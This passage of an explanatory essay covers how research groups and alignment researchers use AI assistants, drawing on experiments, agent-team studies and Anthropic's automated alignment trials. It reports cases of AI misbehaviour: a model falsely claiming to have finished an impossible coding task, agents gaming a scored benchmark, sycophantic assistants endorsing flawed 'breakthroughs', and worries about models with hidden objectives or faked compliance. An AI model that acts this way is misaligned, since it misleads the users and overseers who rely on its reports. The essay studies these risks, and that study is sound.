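Juniors were more satisfied with the decision when the assistant posted only its own counterarguments. One said it made them feel less alone in disagreeing. When the assistant secretly passed on the juniors' own objections, it had the opposite effect. Juniors rated their psychological safety, meaning how safe they felt expressing disagreement, at 3.2 out of 7, compared with about 4.3 without AI. They had hoped the assistant would get their views heard, but then watched the seniors dismiss them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

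Only 24 juniors took part, and they were playing a role. The tasks also had no correct answer, so the experiment shows how dissent felt rather than whether it improved decisions. Across the experiment, groups followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. An assistant that makes disagreement seem normal may be useful in a lab meeting, but it doesn't ensure that anyone acts on an objection.

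### Somebody responsible for the whole

Talking and checking each other's work may not be enough if everyone assumes somebody else is looking at the whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues found this problem in teams of AI agents in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goal was to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

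The two goals could not both be met. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100 = $1,445 per patient. The researchers compared how one agent balanced the goals with how a team of nine did, made up of a manager and eight programmers running the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, it was about 35 points lower.

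A group chat helped some models but not others. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety requirements with a safety lead, a programmer agent that was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it. A safety lead without the document worked well with three of the five models and unevenly with the other two.

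Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did find out, they were less likely to fix it. Once the researchers accounted for these behaviours, the average gap between single agents and teams shrank from 24 points to 4. This analysis depends on another model's reading of the agents' records, and that model had information about how each run ended, which may have influenced its reading.

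The same arrangement had very different effects on different models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the team's result was only about one point lower than the single agent's. In a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. These results support the view that the arrangement matters, but they don't show that it matters more than the model or the task.

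A laboratory can fail in a similar way, though people are not agents. If one person extracts the hospital records, another writes the analysis and a third draws the graphs, each may check their own part carefully without anyone noticing that some patients appear twice.

### One week in the student's group

Suppose the student is planning a follow-up study, and her group wants to use assistants without losing what colleagues contribute. Nobody has tested the week described below as a whole, and some of the choices in it are based only on reasoning.

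On Monday morning, before consulting anyone, she writes half a page about what she wants to measure and what could go wrong. She starts alone because people with enough time did better that way in Zhi and colleagues' experiment. She then takes the page to the colleague who has used the same records. Only reasoning, not experimental evidence, supports asking him before the assistant. He may know something that nobody has written down, and he will hear the problem in her words instead of the assistant's.

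That afternoon she describes the data to an assistant and asks for possible explanations, without mentioning her hypothesis. Batista and Griffiths's number game suggests this approach, but doesn't prove that it works for research questions.

On Tuesday, the researcher takes her questions only to the assistant. She needs to reformat a table, relabel a graph and understand a statistical test she is embarrassed not to know. In the one-day trial by Brodeur and his colleagues, teams with ChatGPT reproduced published results about as often as teams without it, so relying on the assistant probably does little harm to routine work of this kind.

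But an error in the code that selects which patients to include could change the result, so on Wednesday she gives that code to both the assistant and the lab-mate, separately. She gives the assistant a detailed list of things to check, since such instructions roughly doubled the share of planted errors that Claude Code found in astrophysics papers. The lab-mate reads the code without seeing the assistant's report, because a second check is most useful when it catches different errors. When Shi and colleagues showed people a model's answers first, those people were less likely to be right where the model was wrong.

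The lab-mate is also responsible for running the whole analysis, from the raw records to the final graph. This role is based on Srinivasan and colleagues' idea of a safety lead, but only reasoning supports applying it to people.

Before Thursday's lab meeting, everyone writes down what they think the latest results mean. In the experiment by Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues, groups whose members privately favoured different candidates did better. Written notes should help preserve such differences when the supervisor speaks, though the notes themselves are untested. A shared assistant summarizes the discussion and invites quiet members to contribute, as in Córdova and colleagues' experiment. If the student disagrees with her supervisor, she says so herself or asks a colleague to support her. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that sending the objection through the assistant could make her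 feel worse and give the others a reason to ignore it.

On Friday she shows her interpretation to the office-mate who doubts the drug, and to an assistant in a separate conversation. He agrees not to consult an assistant before giving her his view. She chose him because he sincerely disagrees, and in Nemeth's experiments sincere dissent stimulated more original thinking than assigned dissent.

The group also discusses what to study next. Each member brings an idea they had without AI and uses an assistant only to develop it, because the metaphors in Dong and Yakura's experiment became more alike only when GPT-4o supplied them. If somebody has no idea to bring, the group could vary the assistant's role or the material it reads, but the evidence for this is weaker.

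### Before a deadline

The obvious objection is that these habits take too long. Suppose the student spends 30 minutes on the half-page, she and the colleague each spend 30 minutes talking, the lab-mate spends three hours on the code, and six people each spend ten minutes writing notes for the meeting. That is already five and a half hours of the group's time. The assistant can check the code in a few minutes, and the lab-mate has a paper of his own to finish.

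The habits would probably lapse in the week before a deadline, when mistakes are most likely. The student would even have a good reason to drop one of them, since in Zhi and colleagues' study people with only 10 minutes did better with an assistant from the start. A researcher who is always in a hurry could choose sensibly every time and never do the slower thinking that works better when there is time. She might not notice the loss, because participants' ratings of their own thinking hardly differed between arrangements.

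Rules may survive pressure better than good intentions. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, the software blocked access to GPT-4 until people had saved three ideas, so they didn't need self-discipline to wait. A laboratory can't block its members' access to every assistant, but it could refuse to submit a paper until somebody other than the author has run the analysis. It's unclear whether such a rule would last, because a busy lab-mate could have an assistant do the check and sign off on it as his own.

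If the group can keep only two habits, the best two are probably the early conversation about the plan and the separate reading of the code. This too is reasoning rather than a finding. The conversation takes half an hour and could prevent a year of work on an unusable measure. The reading takes much longer, so the group might reserve it for code that determines a main result and let the assistant check the rest alone.

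## What this means for alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to tell whether they do. Suppose a researcher at an AI company has written a test of whether the company's new model tells the truth when a lie would please the user. Like the student with the hospital records, she can show her work to a colleague or to an assistant, but several features of her field make a mistake in the test harder to catch.

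An alignment researcher has few specialists to ask. The Alignment Project, an international fund backed by the UK AI Security Institute and others, supported just over 60 projects in its first round, according to the institute. In 2025 the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment one of the most "under-resourced" challenges of our time (Tech.eu, *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI*, 2025). Other fields are just as short of people, including the study of the lattice problems behind HAWK. In Zollman's simulations, small communities with weak evidence were the ones that most often abandoned the better method.

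Much alignment research takes place in companies that study their own models and consult them all day. Drug companies also test their own products, but a regulator decides whether they can sell them. A researcher at an AI company probably can't describe an unreleased model to a friend at another company. The people she can ask are mostly her own coworkers, and if they resemble the staff in Anthropic's survey, many of them ask the company's assistant first.

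Many of the field's claims also can't be tested quickly. Researchers can't give a model the chance to cause a disaster just to see whether it would. Psychologists and economists make claims that are hard to test too, but their errors can usually go uncorrected for longer without causing serious harm.

In alignment research, unlike almost any other field, the assistant may be the system under study or a closely related model. Suppose a researcher asks her company's model whether her honesty test is a good one. If the model fails to identify some kinds of misleading answer as misleading, it would give those answers to users and also miss that her test leaves them out, even without any ill intent. Psychologists are in a slightly similar position, since they have the biases they study, but they can ask people with very different training. The researcher could ask another company's model, although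 different models also make some of the same errors.

### How much of the research Claude does

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from general instructions while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. The estimate covers all AI research and development, of which alignment research is a part.

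IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation.

Claude both did the work and judged its share of it, so it may have overrated its contribution. But a constant bias could not explain a rise from 1% to 26%, so the rise is more believable than either figure.

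*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes a study by METR, an outside non-profit that tests AI capabilities. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

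Other researchers can't fully check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where something was missing. That is much better than no outside check, and Anthropic may have had good reasons for removing the evidence. But much of it had several plausible interpretations, and critics who might have interpreted it differently can't see it.

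### Keeping pace

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's April 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives the main reason for using AI despite these problems. If AI speeds up the development of more capable models, but making them safe still depends on "slow, scarce humans", those people may run out of time. Carlsmith also favours slowing development, but doubts the world will manage a long pause. Anthropic likewise says it is automating its own alignment research so that safety work can keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

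Carlsmith's goal is an AI system that does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. People sometimes object that this assumes a solution to the problem the system is supposed to solve. Carlsmith replies that building such a system can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Anyone who could build a safe superintelligence unaided could also build the AI researcher, and would then have a great deal of fast, expert help with the remaining work.

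The plan depends on people being able to tell good research from bad, and Carlsmith thinks this is much easier for some kinds of work than for others.

| Kind of work | How people judge it | Example in alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a score improved | Making a model flatter users less often |
| "Normal science" | They compare an explanation with results and test its predictions | Finding out when a model pretends to accept its training |
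| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Deciding what evidence would justify trusting a future model |

People have judged normal science well, mostly because experiments and mathematics expose mistakes. They have done worse in conceptual subjects such as philosophy, where experts often fail to agree. Carlsmith therefore suggests automating the testable work first, then using it to find better ways to judge the rest. For example, AI systems could run thousands of experiments on how a model trained on easy problems behaves on harder ones. The results might help people decide how far to trust the model where nobody can check its answers.

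He also distinguishes between evaluating research by examining it and evaluating it by considering the process that produced it. A researcher reading a colleague's analysis does both. She checks the reasoning, and she also knows that her colleague wanted to get the right answer and would probably have mentioned any doubts. She has less of this second kind of evidence about an assistant, so an equally careful reading should leave her less confident.

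The two kinds of evidence also interact. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and few people could invent such a story. The same story from a superintelligence would be weak evidence, since inventing it would be easy. Likewise, detail and clear organization may be weaker evidence of a safety argument's quality when it comes from a capable model than when it comes from a tired colleague.

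Direct human judgement is also a problem in this field because alignment researchers disagree about which existing research is any good. A company that wants an AI as good as the best experts must first choose the experts. Carlsmith takes some comfort in the money that will go into solving this problem, since many industries need to evaluate AI work that is hard to check. But he notes that the solutions may arrive too late. If a training run fails, a company can try again, but it may not get a second chance if it accepts a mistaken argument that a dangerous model is safe.

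### Research that is convincing and wrong

The most developed case for caution is UK AISI's *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). It argues that even if the AIs doing the research are not trying to sabotage anything, a company could end up with a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. A safety assessment here means an estimate of the probability that the next model is pursuing a hidden objective.

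Bowkis and colleagues begin their argument with how other sciences recover from error. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. They gave up this idea because of Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physics could recover from the mistake because later work exposed it. Bowkis and colleagues say that this process works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, researchers could discover that an assessment was overoptimistic by releasing a dangerous model. People would therefore have to use judgement to catch the most important errors before events revealed them.

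They expect errors in AI-conducted research to be harder to catch than human errors, partly because developers train models on human approval. Suppose a model's research contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 50. Training teaches the model to avoid 40 of those 50 errors but none of the 50 that reviewers miss. Its work now contains 60 errors, but reviewers find only 10 of them, or 17%, where they used to find half. The same 50 errors get through, and reviewers have more reason to think the work is clean because they find fewer errors.

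Models may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes a test for hidden objectives and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model taking the test might see the name and learn what the test is for. Bowkis and colleagues also give a more ordinary example, citing OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible coding task in 29% of attempts. False reports are fairly easy to catch when someone can run the code, but much harder to catch when the task was to interpret an experiment.

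Even if every paper is correct, people can combine their results wrongly. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its next model has a hidden objective, then gets ten results that are each twice as likely if the model has none. If the results are independent, they multiply the odds that the model has no hidden objective by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance that it has one falls to about 0.1%.

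Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same assumption about how models behave. After reading them, the company still sees a one-in-five chance that the assumption is wrong, in which case the results say nothing either way. The chance of a hidden objective is then

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%

That is about 100 times higher, although nobody made a mistake in any of the ten studies. Another hundred studies based on the same assumption could not reduce it below 10%. An eleventh study by somebody who rejects the assumption might help more, which is the usual argument for having a colleague who disagrees. Copies of one model are likely to share assumptions, and they can produce far more papers than people can read.

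Human researchers share assumptions too, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human alignment research has undetected errors. They have good reasons to expect these problems to be worse in research done by AI, but they have not measured the difference. Their point about missing feedback is the strongest, because it would also apply to people working alone.

UK AISI says in its research agenda that automation may be feasible for some parts of alignment research and may hit obstacles in others. The blog post *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that automated researchers may do well at first, when their work is easy to check, and that people may become complacent just before it becomes hard to check.

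In an August 2026 report on its own AI researchers, Anthropic responds directly to Bowkis and colleagues, saying its project is comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person, determines whether a fix works. This is a fair answer for the kind of work in the first row of Carlsmith's table, but somebody still has to judge whether a better score on a deception benchmark means that a model will be honest when it matters. Anthropic also calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much of the field can be judged by benchmarks.

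### Nine copies of Claude on one problem

Anthropic's first large trial of such researchers, in April 2026, used a problem whose solutions could be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. The weak model labels examples, in this case by predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and the strong model has to learn the task from those labels, some of which are wrong. This setup stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

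Wen and colleagues measured success as the "performance gap recovered":

(strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − weak model's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy here is what the strong model achieves when trained on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60% and the best possible is 80%, a strong model that scores 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap.

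Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents working in parallel recovered 0.97 of it within five days. They used about 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. They started with the researchers' code and could invent new methods, while the researchers were tuning existing ones. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. They sometimes raised their scores without solving the problem, in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Still, Wen and colleagues report that the agents succeeded with several approaches the researchers had expected to fail.

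The trial also tested whether copies of one model would come up with different ideas. One team of nine agents received no particular direction. In another, each agent started with a different, deliberately vague direction. Claude sorted their ideas into 11 families of methods so that the researchers could track the variety. The undirected agents soon settled on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The directed agents kept trying a wider range of methods, improved faster and finished with a higher score.

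Each condition had only one team, so some of the difference may be luck. But tests during development gave similar results. When the researchers had Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance, the list again leaned heavily towards self-training. Extra rounds of sampling and debate among copies reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. Different starting points seem to have worked better than asking the same model to be more imaginative.

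The directed agents' approaches stayed varied even though the agents read each other's findings on a shared forum. In the early tests, agents did best when each could browse a full copy of everyone's results. Rosenstock and her colleagues preferred a similar remedy for Zollman's problem, letting everybody see all the evidence while some members keep working on an unpopular approach. A human group could do the same by giving each member a different starting point before anyone consults an assistant.

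The gains carried over only in part. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' ideas to judging mathematical answers and computer code. The best idea worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics, apparently because it relied on the strong model already being fairly good at the task. The researchers then tried a high-scoring idea with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily be noise. They suspect they had not adapted it well, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models the agents started with.

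Nobody could have known this from the score of 0.97. Wen and colleagues found out by testing the ideas in a new setting, and they recommend that others do the same. They could do this because results on their problem can be scored in every setting, whereas a conceptual argument about superintelligence can't be tested on a second dataset.

For now, people can understand what the agents propose, and the researchers spent much less time checking the ideas than inventing them would have taken. They expect the ideas to become harder to understand and check if developers reward agents only for results. They also count it as an advantage over human research that the agents record every failed attempt by default, whereas people usually publish only what worked.

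Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose what to do next, something researchers ask colleagues about. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. But choosing a good next step within a project is a smaller matter than deciding whether the project is worth doing.

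### Breakthroughs that weren't

LessWrong is a web forum where many alignment researchers publish ideas and criticize each other's. Its users have seen unusually closely what happens when an assistant is the only critic. In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, the user eggsyntax warned that a growing number of people wrongly believed they had made an important discovery with the help of a language model, and that far more people had been fooled than had discovered anything.

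This could happen without anyone being foolish. A person has an idea that combines several fields, and no single expert she knows could judge it. The assistant knows a lot of science. If it tells her that the idea is correct and important, then helps her write it up as a paper, she has both an expert opinion and a professional-looking document, but a sycophantic assistant would have given her both even if the idea were bad.

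The first check eggsyntax proposes is to remember that most new scientific ideas are wrong, and to test one's own even when it seems certain. People in the forum discussion that followed added more demanding checks. An author should know the existing research well enough to tell whether somebody has already tried the idea. She should also make it useful to other scientists, which usually means turning a loose analogy into a testable quantitative claim. These checks are good because they don't depend on the assistant being candid. However, they take skills that a newcomer may not have, and people who feel sure of an idea have the least reason to spend months on them.

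People can also decide that the warning doesn't apply to them. One reader who had developed a theory with an assistant's help half believed he was safe because the assistant had only organized his reasoning. He later wrote to experts, heard nothing back, and guessed that they were receiving piles of similar letters. If he was right, false breakthroughs also harm other people, because each one takes some attention from a small number of specialists, and a specialist who stops opening such letters will miss the occasional good one.

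Some work written with an assistant will be good. An Anthropic researcher who was not a lattice expert helped Claude break HAWK, and several of the methods in the weak-to-strong trial were new to the people running it. In both cases, somebody could confirm the result with a test. Ignoring all such work would therefore be a mistake. Where a test exists, asking for it first is a better filter.

Professional alignment researchers know more about the weaknesses of language models than most of the people in these stories, and they have colleagues, so they are probably harder to fool about experimental results. The danger is greater in conceptual work, where an assistant can quickly supply many more arguments for an idea that is elegant, fits what the researcher already believes and can't be tested soon.

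### A standard view of neurons, reopened

The field can still correct itself in the ordinary way, and in late 2026 it was doing so over a basic question about neural networks. An artificial neuron is a small unit whose activity depends on the input. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, once hoped to understand networks one neuron at a time. Many gave up because individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

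The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent several unrelated concepts. If so, studying neurons directly would reveal little. Researchers instead trained a second model to separate the first model's concepts and studied the result.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had himself found that evidence convincing. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an image model with almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He now attributes this to flaws in the model's design, made worse by weak tools. After ordinary design improvements, with the same training data and model size, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls his broader claim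 about neural networks a working hypothesis.

A month later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reported related results from Anthropic. Shone and Dunlap tested three standard objections to studying neurons. Earlier researchers had mostly asked what makes a neuron active, while Shone and Dunlap also asked what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model became active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it was helping the model produce the name "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

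If they are right, part of the field spent years avoiding neurons because a measure made them look harder to interpret than they were. Assistants have found this kind of error hard to detect, because the calculations in the earlier papers could all have been correct, and finding the error required someone to doubt that the measure was the right one.

Agreement between two teams doesn't settle the matter, and others soon began testing it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper from Goodfire, argued that a model needs only a few of its neurons at a time. In one large model, the researchers kept about 8% of the neurons in the parts they tested and switched off the rest, and prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Eighteen days later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported a test on 23 models that allowed the same rise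 in error.

In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons overall that it still needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. So whether larger models are easier to understand depends on whether a researcher cares about the share or the number. Someone who has to read descriptions of all the active neurons would presumably care about the number.

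None of this is evidence about the effects of consulting assistants. Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose some neurons with the help of a Claude agent for a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, but they used the agent as a research tool and were studying other companies' models. The dispute does illustrate how quickly outsiders can test a claim when they have what they need. The models were open, so inneratom-ai could repeat the central measurement without Goodfire's permission.

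That is not true of the models that matter most. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their private models, though some of it probably does. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's newest models can solve more problems without putting their reasoning into words, which makes it more important to look inside them. If Anthropic's researchers misread what they find there, only their colleagues and the company's own models may be able to notice.
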